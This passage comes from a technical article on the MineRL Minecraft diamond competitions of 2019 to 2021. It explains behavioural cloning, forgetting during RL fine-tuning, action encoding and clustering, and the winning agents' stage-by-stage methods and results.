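Variety among players can't fully explain the unstable scores, because the same instability occurs without it. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) used ample data to clone a simulated walking robot's controller, which always took the same action in the same situation. The test loss fell smoothly, yet the clone's reward swung widely, even between consecutive updates. They traced the swings to the random selection of examples in each training batch, which slightly changes the network. Over a long episode, the resulting small differences in its actions grow into large ones. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training removed most of the swings.

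Although the agent learned without practice, choosing which version of it to use still required letting it play. In their later tests, Amiranashvili and colleagues saved eight versions per run, played 100 episodes with each, and counted only the best version's score. If every episode ran to full length, this would take 14.4 million frames per run, more than the contest's whole sample budget.

Robotics researchers have since met the same problem. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the version of a policy with the lowest test loss, or the last version trained, performed 10 to 100 per cent worse than the best version. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a large pretrained model to move a chess king with a robot arm. With 100 demonstrations, the test loss was lowest at about 2,000 updates,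 when the arm never succeeded. By the end of training the loss had more than doubled, but the arm succeeded in 10 per cent of trials. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between a policy's best test loss and its success at inserting a connector it had picked up.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared 82 trained policies over 930 trials on a real robot arm. Within each type of model, policies with a lower error on unseen demonstrations succeeded more often, but the error predicted success no better than the number of training demonstrations did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not help predict success. The most common failure was an arm that never left its resting position. Tests on human recordings cannot detect this failure, because the person always moved. For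 one model, the error predicted success well in the trials where the arm started moving.

Some of these newer models are trained to remove artificial noise from recorded actions, and Cowling found that their test loss could rise while the actions they produced became more accurate. This finding does not explain the Minecraft result, because the network there predicted actions directly, but the advice to judge a clone by how well it plays applies to both kinds of model.

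### How practice erased imitated skills

The i4DS agent began as a much weaker clone than mc_rl's, averaging 16.2 points in tests by Scheller and colleagues. They then trained it further with IMPALA, a policy-gradient method in which several copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner. This lowered the average to 2.9 points, less than the 3 points an agent earns for obtaining a log and some planks.

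The damage came from the order of the subtasks. Every episode begins with a search for wood, but only some reach stone and very few reach iron, so most of the agent's new experience is of the earliest subtasks. One network handles all the subtasks with the same weights, so training it to chop trees better also changes what the agent does underground, and the agent gets there too rarely to correct the damage. If chopping also gets worse, the agent reaches the later stages even less often.

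Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, later described this as a general problem. They divide a task into near situations, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it can reach only through the near ones. An agent trained by imitation may handle both fairly well, but its small errors keep it in the near situations at first. While it trains on those, it loses its skill in the far ones.

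They tested this in NetHack, a dungeon game with many levels. Their clone had learned from 115 billion steps played by a rule-based program and scored over 5,000 points, although it rarely got beyond the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it did not recover. When they added a penalty for departing from the clone's original behaviour, the score rose above 10,000.

### Four protections

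Scheller and colleagues changed the practice phase in four ways. First, they added experience replay, so that the agent trained on stored play as well as new play. This let it learn more than once from the rare episodes in which it got far.

Stored play comes from an older version of the policy, though, and a policy gradient normally needs fresh play. IMPALA corrects for this by weighting each step:

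$$\rho = \min\left(\bar{\rho}, \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\right)$$

Here $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the action's probability under the older policy, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is its probability under the current one. If that probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the step counts for one fifth as much. The constant $\bar{\rho}$ caps the weight so that a few steps cannot dominate the update.

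The second change was to use separate networks for the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates future reward. Cloning trains only the actor, so the critic is still untrained when reinforcement learning begins. If the two share layers, the large early corrections to the critic also alter the layers that the imitated policy uses.

An untrained critic also distorts the advantage $A$ by which the policy gradient weights each step. If the critic expects too much, sensible actions get negative advantages, and the learner makes them less likely. The third change, advantage clipping, replaces negative advantages with zero, so that the update for one step becomes:

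$$\rho\,\max(A, 0)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

A step with an advantage of 2 affects the policy as before, while one with an advantage of −2 has no effect. The agent reinforces actions that turn out better than expected and no longer unlearns imitated actions because of bad estimates. But it can unlearn a bad action only indirectly, when a competing action becomes more likely.

The fourth change was a penalty from CLEAR, a method that Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*. For each stored step, it compares the current policy with the one that played the step:

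$$L_{\text{policy-cloning}} = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \log \frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

The penalty is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability. If the probability of one of them falls to 0.1, the penalty is 0.51, and if it falls to 0.01, the penalty is 1.61. The agent can change how often it takes each action, but the penalty is large if it almost stops taking one that the old policy often took. CLEAR has a similar term for the critic, the squared difference between its old and new estimates.

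Rolnick and colleagues had tested CLEAR on an agent that learned three navigation tasks in a repeating cycle. On the first task, the agent's average reward over all of training was 18.0 without protection, 28.7 with replay alone and 31.4 with replay and the penalties, so most of the gain came from replay. An agent that trained on that task alone got 29.2. The penalties apply only to situations in the stored play, so in Minecraft they cannot protect a skill that the agent has never used in its own play. An agent that had copied iron smelting from the recordings but never reached iron ore could still forget how to smelt iron.

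The i4DS agent averaged 16.2 points before practice, 2.9 after practice without the four changes, and 39.9 after practice with all four. Its contest score was almost the same, at 40.80.

### What practice added

The 39.9 comes from three training runs, each tested on 100 episodes, with a spread of ±8.1. If that is the standard deviation between runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is about 20 to 60. That is narrow enough to distinguish protected practice from the collapse to 2.9, and probably from the clone's 16.2, but far too wide to rank i4DS against mc_rl, whose score was in any case the best of four runs.

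Practice more than doubled a weak clone's score, but the new score was no higher than that of mc_rl's strong clone, which had no practice. Neither team tried practice with protection on the stronger clone, so their results do not show whether practice would have improved it.

The results of CDS, the winner, fit the same pattern. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 20.72 to 55.08, and longer pre-training then raised it to 61.61. Only the log-collecting network was trained with reinforcement learning. Separate networks handled the later stages, so they kept the skills learned from human demonstrations even if the first network lost some of its own. Under the 2019 budget, reinforcement learning improved an imitating agent when something protected its later skills. In the one direct test on the whole task without such protection, the agent's performance collapsed.

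Current robot models forget far less. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, used reinforcement learning to train a large pretrained model on a series of manipulation tasks. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them, success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points. It fell by 40.9 points when they trained all the weights. The average success of a small network with 12 million parameters dropped by 53.7 points, to 13.1 per cent. The 2019 agents were closer to that small network, since the rules required them to start from random weights.

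Keeping a model close to what it learned by imitation can still reduce the amount of reinforcement learning it needs. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) trained a robot model with PPO and penalised it for departing from a copy trained by imitation. The penalty faded to zero during training, much as the human data did in ForgER. Staroverov and Panov had also worked on the 2019 winner. After one million steps, the model succeeded in 93 per cent of familiar situations and 77 per cent of unfamiliar ones. PPO alone needed two million steps to reach about the same level. A model that started from the imitation-trained weights but had no penalty still improved over one million steps, from 82 to 87 per cent in familiar situations and from 62 to 69 per cent in unfamiliar ones.

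## 2020 and 2021: the same task with the meaning of actions hidden

Milani and colleagues observed that teams in the 2019 contest put a lot of effort into choosing their agents' actions by hand. Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, the proposal for the second contest, that the rules had let teams specify actions as they liked, provided their choice did not depend on the state of the game. The organisers had changed the action labels for the final round, but the new labels still carried meaning. In 2020 they kept the task, the rewards, the recordings and the eight million frames of practice, but hid the meaning of the actions and the inventory.

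### Actions as 64 numbers

In 2019 an agent pressed keys such as forward and picked items such as planks from a menu. In 2020 it had to send the game a list of 64 numbers instead. It still received a readable screen image, but another 64 numbers replaced the item counts and the tool in its hand. The organisers encoded the recordings in the same way, so a team could see that a player had sent a particular list of numbers, but not that the list meant turning left while attacking.

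To make the code, the organisers trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder $g_\theta$ turns an action into a list of numbers, and the decoder $f_\theta$ turns the list back into an action. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) give the training loss in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*. In slightly simplified notation it is:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[d\big(f_\theta(g_\theta(y)),\,y\big) + H\big(g_\theta(y),\,Z\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[H\big(f_\theta(z),\,X\big)\right]$$

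Here $X$ is the set of valid actions, and $Z$ is the set of permitted codes, which contains every list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. The loss is an average over random actions $y$ from $X$ and random codes $z$ from $Z$.

The first term, $d$, measures how much an action changes when the networks encode and then decode it. It is a squared difference for the camera angles and a cross-entropy for the keys and menus. If $d$ is close to zero, the encoding loses almost no information, and an agent can still take every action in the original game.

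The function $H$ is a penalty for lying outside a set. It is zero inside the set and grows in a straight line outside it. For codes, it adds up the amounts by which the 64 numbers go beyond the limits:

$$H(z, Z) = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \max(|z_i| - 1,\; 0)$$

If one number is 1.3, another is −1.1 and the rest are within the limits, the penalty is 0.4. The second term of the loss uses $H$ to keep the code of every action within the limits. The third term penalises the decoder when it does not turn random codes into valid actions, so that the game can carry out any permitted code an agent sends.

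The organisers trained the networks until the error was at most $10^{-12}$. They chose 64 numbers because that was enough to hold all the information but few enough for reinforcement learning to work within the time limit. They made a separate code for the inventory in the same way.

Teams might still have found out by experiment which code made the agent jump, so the organisers switched to a new code in round 2, when they retrained the agents, and changed the textures as well. The rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020* treat any attempt to get round the encoding as a violation. They also forbid compound actions such as walking forward for two seconds, extra rewards for approaching tree-like objects, and controllers that switch sub-policies when the agent has a certain item, because a controller had to learn when to switch. Unlike the earlier rules, they allow publicly available pretrained models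 that nobody had trained on Minecraft.

The organisers also added a track for agents that learned from the recordings alone, so that these would not have to compete with agents that practised.

### Clustering human actions

Few learning methods work well with 64 continuous numbers per action. Mao and colleagues, who entered as HelloWorld, got poor results from a reinforcement-learning method designed for continuous actions. The team NoActionWasted tried to train a network directly on the codes, without success. Both teams instead used K-means clustering to reduce the codes to a short list, as did at least four of the top nine teams.

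K-means sorts points into $K$ groups. A team takes a sample of the codes that players sent and places $K$ centres among them. The algorithm assigns each code to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its codes, and repeats the two steps until the centres settle. This reduces the total squared distance between the codes $a_j$ and their nearest centres $c_k$:

$$\sum_j \min_k \lVert a_j - c_k \rVert^2$$

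The $K$ centres become the agent's actions. To take action 7, the agent sends the seventh centre, and the decoder translates it into key presses. The team doesn't need to know what any of the codes mean, and its training program can repeat the clustering when the organisers change the encoding. The centres also leave out most of the combinations that people never use.

MineRL's tutorial *K-means exploration* shows teams how to sort 100,000 codes from the Treechop recordings into about 30 groups. It recommends comparing an agent that picks group centres at random with one that picks codes at random, to see how much more sensibly the first one explores. All four example agents that Preferred Networks wrote for the contest also used K-means.

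With too few clusters, however, an agent may be unable to do the task at all. At the rates the team UEFDRL measured in 2019, a sample of 100,000 codes would contain only about 10 to 30 examples of each crafting command. K-means counts every frame equally, so it can often reduce the total distance more by splitting a large group of slightly different movements than by giving 20 crafting codes their own centre. The crafting codes then end up in a larger group and hardly affect its average, so the centre decodes to an ordinary movement. An agent with no action for making planks can never score more than 1 point.

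NoActionWasted used 150 clusters because rare but important actions disappeared when there were fewer. Preferred Networks' *pfrl baselines for the minerl competition* describes a more direct remedy. The company separated the actions that changed the inventory code from those that did not, then clustered each set by itself, so that crafting commands were not lost among millions of frames of walking. The team MajiManji looked for actions that players took only a few times per episode but in most episodes. Its controller occasionally picked one of these at random, in case the sub-policies had not learned to use them.

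### Lower scores and a disqualification

The top nine teams averaged 16.42 in the final round of 2020, down from 25.84 in 2019. The team cit-ec.de inflated the 2020 average, coming first with 72.51 after scoring only 6.40 in round 1. The organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules, according to a footnote in Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, which does not specify the violation. Without cit-ec.de, only six teams scored any points in the final round, and the average over nine places drops to 8.4.

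HelloWorld moved up to first place with a score of 39.55. michal_opanowicz came second with 13.29 and NoActionWasted third with 12.79, and both had entered the imitation-only track. No agent obtained a diamond.

The best results from imitation alone suggest that hiding the actions lowered scores considerably. In 2019 mc_rl scored 42.41 with 130 actions that the team had chosen by hand. The winner of the 2020 imitation track used the same type of image network with 120 clusters and scored less than a third as much. The two years also differed in other ways. Twice as many teams took part in 2020, but they made fewer submissions, 513 compared with 662 in 2019. Guss and colleagues think this was partly because of the pandemic.

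MichalOp describes that winning agent in *Using supervised learning to train an RNN that tries to do something*. Its image network feeds into an LSTM, a network with a memory that carries information from one frame to the next. MichalOp trained the agent on sequences of 100 consecutive frames from Treechop and ObtainIronPickaxe, leaving out the ObtainDiamond recordings because they seemed too noisy and made the agent worse. In most episodes the agent got as far as a stick or a crafting table.

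The encoding also made it harder to enlarge the training data. A team that mirrored the images, as mc_rl had done, needed to swap left and right in the actions, but in 2020 the organisers hid which codes those were. MichalOp still flipped the images, but could not have changed the actions to match without knowing this.

### SEIHAI's five agents

HelloWorld's entry, SEIHAI, divides the task among five agents and trains each in a different way.

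The first chops trees. It trains with a method called SQIL, in Treechop and then in ObtainDiamond. In the second phase it learns only from the parts of the recordings before the player made planks, because later scenes of digging and crafting could mislead it. Mao and colleagues describe this restriction as crucial.

The second agent makes a wooden pickaxe. It is a small behavioural clone that takes only the inventory code as input, since the inventory determines what a player can craft. The team trained it only on moments in the recordings when an action changed the inventory.

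The third digs for stone. It learns from the recordings, using the same large-margin loss as DQfD, and does not practise in the game. Practice would have been difficult because the team could not start the game with a player who already had a wooden pickaxe.

The fourth agent makes the stone pickaxe and the furnace. It picks at random from the clustered crafting actions until it has both. The order does not matter, and a crafting command does little harm if the agent cannot carry it out yet. The fifth looks for iron ore by mixing the stone-digging policy with a growing share of random actions.

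A scheduler decides which of the five should act. The team split each recording into five parts and trained a classifier to tell which part the current state belonged to. Switching at every reward would not have worked, because the first log brings a reward but is not enough for a wooden pickaxe. The team instead ended the tree-chopping part when the player had the minimum number of logs needed to get as far as a stone pickaxe. The organisers accepted this threshold because it came from the recordings.

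SEIHAI obtained no wood in 72 of the 200 official test episodes, often because it started in water, in a desert or on a cliff. It made both the stone pickaxe and the furnace in 61 episodes and found iron ore in 14. The two items made by random crafting contributed about 20 of its 39.55 points. In round 1, the team submitted only the first three agents and scored 19.84.

### SQIL: a reward for staying close to human play

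A behavioural clone learns what to do in situations that people got into, but not how to get back to those situations after a mistake. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) addresses this with reinforcement learning that ignores the game's rewards. It gives a reward of 1 to every step in the human recordings and 0 to every step the agent takes. It stores both in a replay buffer and trains on batches that are half human steps and half agent steps.

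The agent learns by a variant of Q-learning that replaces the highest value in the next situation with a smooth approximation. For a set of steps $D$ with constant reward $r$, the error is:

$$\delta^2(D, r) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a,s') \in D}\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}\right)^2$$

If two actions have values of 5 and 1, the logarithm gives 5.02, which is close to the maximum. SQIL minimises the sum of the errors on the two kinds of steps:

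$$L = \delta^2(D_{\text{human}}, 1) + \lambda\,\delta^2(D_{\text{agent}}, 0)$$

The factor $\lambda$ is usually 1. The agent chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$.

The agent learns to return to the recorded situations without anyone having shown it how. Its reward outside them is zero, but Q-learning also passes back the value of what comes next. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent is one step away from a recorded situation worth 10. The step back brings no reward itself but is worth about 9, because it leads to a situation where imitation is rewarded. A step further away, which leaves the agent two steps from the recorded situation, is worth only about 7.3.

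As the agent improves, more of its own steps resemble human ones, yet they still carry a reward of 0. The even split between human and agent steps limits this problem, since the average reward for human-like behaviour cannot fall below one half.

Reddy and colleagues also show that SQIL is closely related to cloning. Apart from a term for the starting situation, its updates point in the same direction as those of cloning with an added penalty for values that are inconsistent from one situation to the next. SQIL did better than ordinary cloning in their tests on simple games and simulated bodies.

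SQIL alone does not explain why SEIHAI won. The team Rabbits used a variant of SQIL, with a separate Q-network for each of ten stages, and scored 5.16.

### The 2021 research track

In 2021 the organisers kept these rules for what they now called the research track and added a new track with far looser rules. They dropped the imitation-only track because teams tended to combine imitation with practice. X3, a team from the Chinese company Tencent, won the research track with 76.97, the highest score under the original limits in any of the three years. WinOrGoHome came second with 22.97, SneakySquids third with 14.35 and JBR_HSE fourth with 10.33.

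WinOrGoHome used only imitation learning. It started from NoActionWasted's 2020 agent and nearly doubled its score with a few changes. Because crafting commands are rare, the team weighted each frame in the cloning loss by how much the inventory code changed, so that a single frame of crafting could count for more than many frames of walking. It also gave the network the current reward as an input, which helps distinguish one stage of the task from another, and trained it to predict future reward as a side task.

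SneakySquids fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on text from the web, to predict players' actions from the previous ten seconds of play. The pretrained model learned faster and scored higher than a similar network with random starting weights. The team dropped recordings with below-average results, which made an already small dataset smaller. Its best agent scored 22.54 in round 1 but only 14.35 after retraining in round 2.

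### JueWu-MC stage by stage

X3's agent has seven stages, which Lin, Li and colleagues (2021, *JueWu-MC*) derived from the rewards in the recordings. If players took a long time to earn the next reward, that step became its own stage. Steps that followed each other quickly, such as making planks, sticks and a crafting table, became one stage. A controller predicts the stage from the inventory code, much like SEIHAI's scheduler. Each stage has its own clusters of actions, ranging from 3 for some of the crafting to 64 for chopping trees.

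The tree-chopping policy combines SQIL with what the team calls action-aware representation learning. The idea is that the agent should use different parts of the image to evaluate different actions, because each action affects a particular part of the view. Attacking changes the block straight ahead, while turning the camera changes almost everything.

To find those parts, the team first trained a simple predictor for each action. It takes the network's internal map of the image, $f(s)$, and predicts the map one step later, $f(s')$. The team then froze the predictor $g_a$ and trained a mask $m$, which gives every cell of the map a number between 0 and 1, by minimising:

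$$\big\lVert g_a\big((1-m)\odot f(s)\big) - f(s')\big\rVert \;-\; \eta\,\big\lVert g_a\big(m\odot f(s)\big) - f(s')\big\rVert$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying cell by cell. The first part is small if the predictor still works without the cells the mask selects. The second part, which the team weighted by $\eta = 0.1$, favours masks that select cells from which the predictor does badly. Together they steer the mask towards cells that make the outcome of the action hard to predict. The policy then receives $(1+m)\odot f(s)$, which doubles cells with a mask value of 1 and leaves those with a value of 0 unchanged.

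In the examples that Lin and colleagues show, the mask for attacking highlights the objects in front of the agent, and the masks for turning highlight the areas that change most. Producing these masks did not require anyone to label trees.

The team also gave the tree-chopping agent rewards that increased as it got closer to a rewarding situation. Kanervisto and colleagues write that the rules prohibited such reward shaping. The detailed 2020 rules prohibit it only if it depends on hand-coded functions of the state, and a team could measure closeness from the recordings without such functions. Lin and colleagues do not explain how they measured closeness. The organisers checked the code in both rounds and let the result stand.

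For the wooden pickaxe, the team used imitation alone but first made the recordings more uniform. Some players make sticks before the crafting table and others after it, so a clone may be trained on different actions for nearly the same situation. For consistency filtering, the team listed the actions that changed the state in each recording, in order of first appearance, and discarded every recording that did not follow the most common sequence. They then trained ten clones on different subsets of the remaining recordings and had them vote on each action, so that one clone's mistake would not matter if most of the others were right.

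The third stage, mining stone, uses only DQfD's pre-training on the recordings, without practice. In the fourth, the agent makes a furnace by picking at random among three actions. The team found this worked about as well as the ten voting clones, which is plausible since the right command comes up one time in three on average. The sixth stage, making the iron pickaxe, works the same way.

Searching for iron ore in the fifth stage is harder, and here the agent practises with PPO, the action-aware masks and a second technique, discriminator-based self-imitation. The agent stores its successful and failed attempts separately. A network called the discriminator learns to tell from a situation $s$ which kind of attempt it came from, and gives a number $D(s)$ close to 1 for success and close to 0 for failure. The agent then receives a bonus or a penalty for the situation it moves into:

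$$\bar{r} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } D(s') > 0.9 \\ -1 & \text{if } D(s') < 0.1 \end{cases}$$

The team multiplied this by 0.01 so that it would not outweigh the real reward. Situations in between bring neither bonus nor penalty. An earlier form of self-imitation learned only from actions that turned out better than expected and ignored the rest of the agent's experience. The discriminator also uses failures, and its bonus can guide the agent back after it has strayed. The discriminator needs some successes to learn from, so the agent has to find its first iron ore without this help. The team trained the policy for the last stage, the diamond, the same way.

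Lin and colleagues removed each of the three main techniques in turn. The masks and the voting clones mattered more than self-imitation, which the agent uses only late in the task. With all three techniques, the agent passed the best previous result after 0.5 million frames of practice, or about 28 full episodes, and reached 100 points after 2.5 million frames.

### Where the runs ended

Lin and colleagues also compare how often JueWu-MC and SEIHAI completed each stage after completing the one before.

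| Stage | JueWu-MC's method | JueWu-MC | SEIHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wood | SQIL with masks | 92% | 64% |
| 2. Wooden pickaxe | Ten voting clones | 96% | 78.6% |
| 3. Stone | DQfD pre-training | 96% | 78.3% |
| 4. Furnace | Random choice | 87% | 84.7% |
| 5. Iron ore | PPO with masks and self-imitation | 46% | 23% |
| 6. Iron pickaxe | Random choice | 11% | 0% |
| 7. Diamond | As for iron ore | 0% | 0% |

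Multiplying the first five rates puts the share of runs that reached iron ore at about 34 per cent for JueWu-MC and 8 per cent for SEIHAI. SEIHAI's actual share is 7 per cent, or 14 of 200 episodes. The calculated figure is slightly high because SEIHAI's second-stage rate leaves out 11 episodes that ended with only a log.

JueWu-MC was thus more than four times as likely to find iron. Its success rate in the search for ore was twice as high, and its improvements in the first three stages together contributed a factor of slightly more than two. Both agents crafted at random in the fourth stage, so it made almost no difference. The search for iron had also held back the 2019 winner.

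SEIHAI's figures in the table are from the official evaluation, while JueWu-MC's must come from the team's own runs, which scored above 100. JueWu-MC's rates imply an average of about 114 points, far above its official 76.97. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower official score to the contest platform's update from MineRL 0.3.7 to 0.4.2, which they say hurt many teams. JueWu-MC was still well ahead in the official results, but the table probably overstates the gap.

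Neither agent obtained a diamond in any run. The rates imply that only about 4 in 100 JueWu-MC runs produced an iron pickaxe, so its diamond policy was rarely tested.

### How general the methods were

The organisers wanted methods that would work outside Minecraft, and Guss and colleagues judged the 2020 contest a success in this respect. They write that the encoding "completely prevented teams from action shaping and feature engineering". They have a good case about the actions, since no team could write "craft a pickaxe" into its program and every final agent had to learn from recordings in an encoding its makers had never seen.

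But the same paper acknowledges that teams still knew they were dealing with Minecraft, and that this knowledge shows in the structure of their agents, such as in the choice of hierarchical methods. SEIHAI's developers, for example, knew that the task alternates between gathering and crafting, that crafting does not require looking at the screen, and that an agent should collect plenty of wood before moving on. They took the exact number of logs from the recordings, but they had to know the game to see that this number would be useful. Lin and colleagues likewise chose a different learning method for each stage, based on what a player has to do there.

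JueWu-MC's rule for dividing the recordings depends only on when rewards arrive, so it could apply to any task with a series of intermediate rewards. But the agents that assumed less about the task did much worse. JBR_HSE, which scored 10.33, cut the recordings into equal lengths of time, trained a clone on each piece and used a Q-network to choose among the clones. This required no knowledge of items or stages. The second- and third-placed agents of 2021 used a single network for the whole task and scored less than a third as much as JueWu-MC. These agents differ in too many ways to tell how much of X3's lead came from knowing the game, but there is no evidence here that a general method could have matched it.

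Guss and colleagues proposed a direct test in which the organisers would train each team's code on a second task outside Minecraft, encoded in the same way. A program that relied on the structure of the diamond task would have failed this test. The 2021 research track kept ObtainDiamond as its only task.

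## 2019 to 2021: what reinforcement learning achieved without demonstrations

In pure reinforcement learning (RL), the agent learns only from the reward, without recordings of people. This method assumes the least about a task. It did badly whenever the contests limited practice to eight million frames. In 2021 the organisers added a track without that limit, and an agent trained by pure RL won it with 21 diamonds in 100 episodes.

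### Scores under the frame limit

Two of the top nine teams in 2019 used no human data. Milani and colleagues report that Elytra came eighth with 8.25 points, using a modified version of the Rainbow algorithm, and karolisram came ninth with 7.87, using a modified PPO. The organisers gave karolisram a research prize for not using the recordings. Both scores are about half of what i4DS's weak clone averaged before any reinforcement learning.

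Rainbow is Q-learning with six improvements. Two of them, the second network and the multi-step target, are also part of DQfD. Preferred Networks describe the other four. The agent trains more often on stored steps where its estimate was far off. Its network estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds. The network predicts a whole distribution of future rewards, not just the average as in ordinary Q-learning. It also contains adjustable noise, which makes the agent try different actions.

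Two of the four example agents that the company wrote for the 2020 contest, Rainbow and PDDDQN, learned without demonstrations. PDDDQN has three of Rainbow's six improvements. Guss and colleagues list their scores next to those of the two examples that learned from recordings. The last column of the table converts each score into items, assuming that the agent either got exactly that far in an episode or got nothing, though real agents' results vary more.

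| Agent | Year | Learned from recordings | Score | Equivalent in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elytra (Rainbow) | 2019 | No | 8.25 | Sticks and a crafting table in 75% of episodes |
| karolisram (PPO) | 2019 | No | 7.87 | Sticks and a crafting table in 72% |
| SQIL example | 2020 | Yes | 2.94 | Planks in 98% |
| DQfD example | 2020 | Yes | 2.39 | Planks in 80% |
| Rainbow example | 2020 | No | 0.42 | A log in 42% |
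| PDDDQN example | 2020 | No | 0.11 | A log in 11% |

The average scores limit how often each agent can have succeeded. Making a wooden pickaxe brings an episode's total to 19 points, so Elytra's agent made one in at most 43 per cent of episodes. The Rainbow example found no wood in at least 58 per cent of episodes, and PDDDQN found none in at least 89 per cent.

The 2020 figures are a poor measure of what demonstrations are worth, though. Preferred Networks gave the Rainbow and PDDDQN agents only the screen image, without the inventory. To teach Rainbow to chop trees, they trained it in a variant of the task that rewards every log, but an agent that only chops trees can score at most 1 in the contest. The SQIL example could craft because it had separate clusters for crafting commands. Rainbow and PDDDQN also relied on some human data, since their lists of actions came from clustering the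 recordings.

### Tests on simpler tasks

Before the first contest, Guss and colleagues trained two agents by reinforcement learning alone on the easiest MineRL tasks. The agents chose from only ten actions and trained for about 12 million frames, 50% more than the contest allowed. In Treechop, random play collected 3.8 logs. Q-learning did no better, and A2C, a policy-gradient method, collected 2.6. In the version of Navigate that gives a reward only on arrival, neither agent scored anything in its best 100 consecutive episodes, while a random agent reached the goal about once.

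But when Navigate rewarded every bit of distance gained, Q-learning without recordings scored 56 points, ten times as many as the behavioural clone, though people scored 164. A2C still scored below zero. So one of the two pure RL methods could learn to move around in Minecraft, provided it got feedback on its progress at almost every step.

Amiranashvili and colleagues tested Rainbow with the 130 actions they had chosen for their clone. It beat random play in Treechop but not in ObtainIronPickaxe or ObtainDiamond. In Treechop, it earned a reward in only two of three training runs, while the clone came close to the maximum of 64 logs after 50,000 training updates. The third Rainbow run collected no logs, which is worse than random play with Guss and colleagues' ten actions. This suggests that the choice of actions mattered at least as much as the learning method.

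However, in 2019 MineRL announced that Preferred Networks' first example agents, which included Rainbow and PPO and did not use the recordings, had "solved" Treechop. The announcement gives no scores. If the claim is right, pure RL could learn to chop trees with a suitable set-up, at least when the agent started in a forest holding an iron axe.

### How rarely an agent meets a reward

Before the first contest, the organisers wrote in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) that rewards this sparse call for efficient exploration, human examples to start from, or extra rewards inferred from human behaviour. After three contests, Kanervisto and colleagues wrote that it had taken so long for any agent to get a diamond because the important events are rare, the frame limit is strict, and the simulator is slow.

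Even the first log is difficult to get. According to *MineRL Competition 2019*, the project page of that year's fourth-placed team, CraftRL, an agent in ObtainDiamond has to attack for more than 65 frames in a row to break a log. If an untrained agent presses the attack key at random in half of all frames, the probability that it holds the key for 65 frames from any given moment is $2^{-65}$, or about 1 in 37 billion billion. It also has to keep looking at the same block.

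CraftRL therefore gave its agent an action that attacks for 35 frames. Two in a row are enough to break a log. The team used four actions for chopping trees, so an agent that faces a trunk and chooses among them at random picks that pair once in 16 attempts on average.

Crafting takes several commands. To make a wooden pickaxe, the agent has to make a crafting table, place it, face it and give the command for the pickaxe. Making the table earns a reward but placing it doesn't, so the agent has to place the table and then make the pickaxe by chance before it learns that either command was useful.

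A rough calculation shows how often this would happen to a Q-learning agent. Assume that:

- The agent begins each episode with the planks and sticks it needs and a crafting table, and can replace a table it leaves behind.
- It chooses from 130 actions and decides once every eight frames, which gives 2,250 decisions per episode.
- It acts at random in 10 per cent of its decisions, and its learned behaviour does not yet include either command.
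- It stays within reach of a table for ten decisions, or four seconds, after placing it.

Each command then comes up about once in 1,300 decisions. The expected number of pickaxes per episode is the number of tables placed times the chance of giving the second command in time:

$$\frac{2{,}250}{1{,}300} \times \frac{10}{1{,}300} \approx 0.013$$

That is one pickaxe in 75 episodes, or about six in the 444 full episodes that the sample budget allows, so the agent would have to learn from about six successes among a million decisions. Real agents would do worse, because they first have to gather the wood. Under the same assumptions, an agent that always acted at random would make more than one pickaxe per episode, but in practice it would hardly ever have the wood.

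The agent faces the same problem at the stone pickaxe, the furnace and the iron pickaxe, and fewer episodes reach each successive step. Human recordings help because they show the agent the right pair of commands. A programmer can also help by writing the rule in a line or two of code.

MineRL runs at no more than 300 frames per second for each copy of the game, and each copy occupies several processor cores. At that speed eight million frames take about seven and a half hours, well within the four days that the 2021 research track allowed for training, so speed did not limit individual contest runs. But trying out many settings beforehand took teams a lot of computing time, and reinforcement learning depends heavily on its settings. Kanervisto and colleagues point out that Danijar Hafner had been able to compare methods more thoroughly by building a Minecraft-like game from scratch. The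 contest hardware also limited the variety of training experience. Scheller and colleagues could run only five copies of the game at once, so the experience their agent collected at any one time was very similar.

### Scripting the crafting

If crafting is the main obstacle, an agent that doesn't have to craft should do much better. Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) tested this on ObtainDiamond, outside the contest, in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*. They started with a plain Q-learning agent and added some tricks that contestants in various games had used. They trained each version five times without demonstrations and tested each trained agent on 200 episodes.

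| Version | Mean score | Best of five runs | Highest score in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 5.4 | 35 |
| With extra rewards and one agent per item | 4.5 ± 0.7 | 5.4 | 99 |
| With scripted crafting as well | 33.5 ± 5.6 | 41.4 | 547 |

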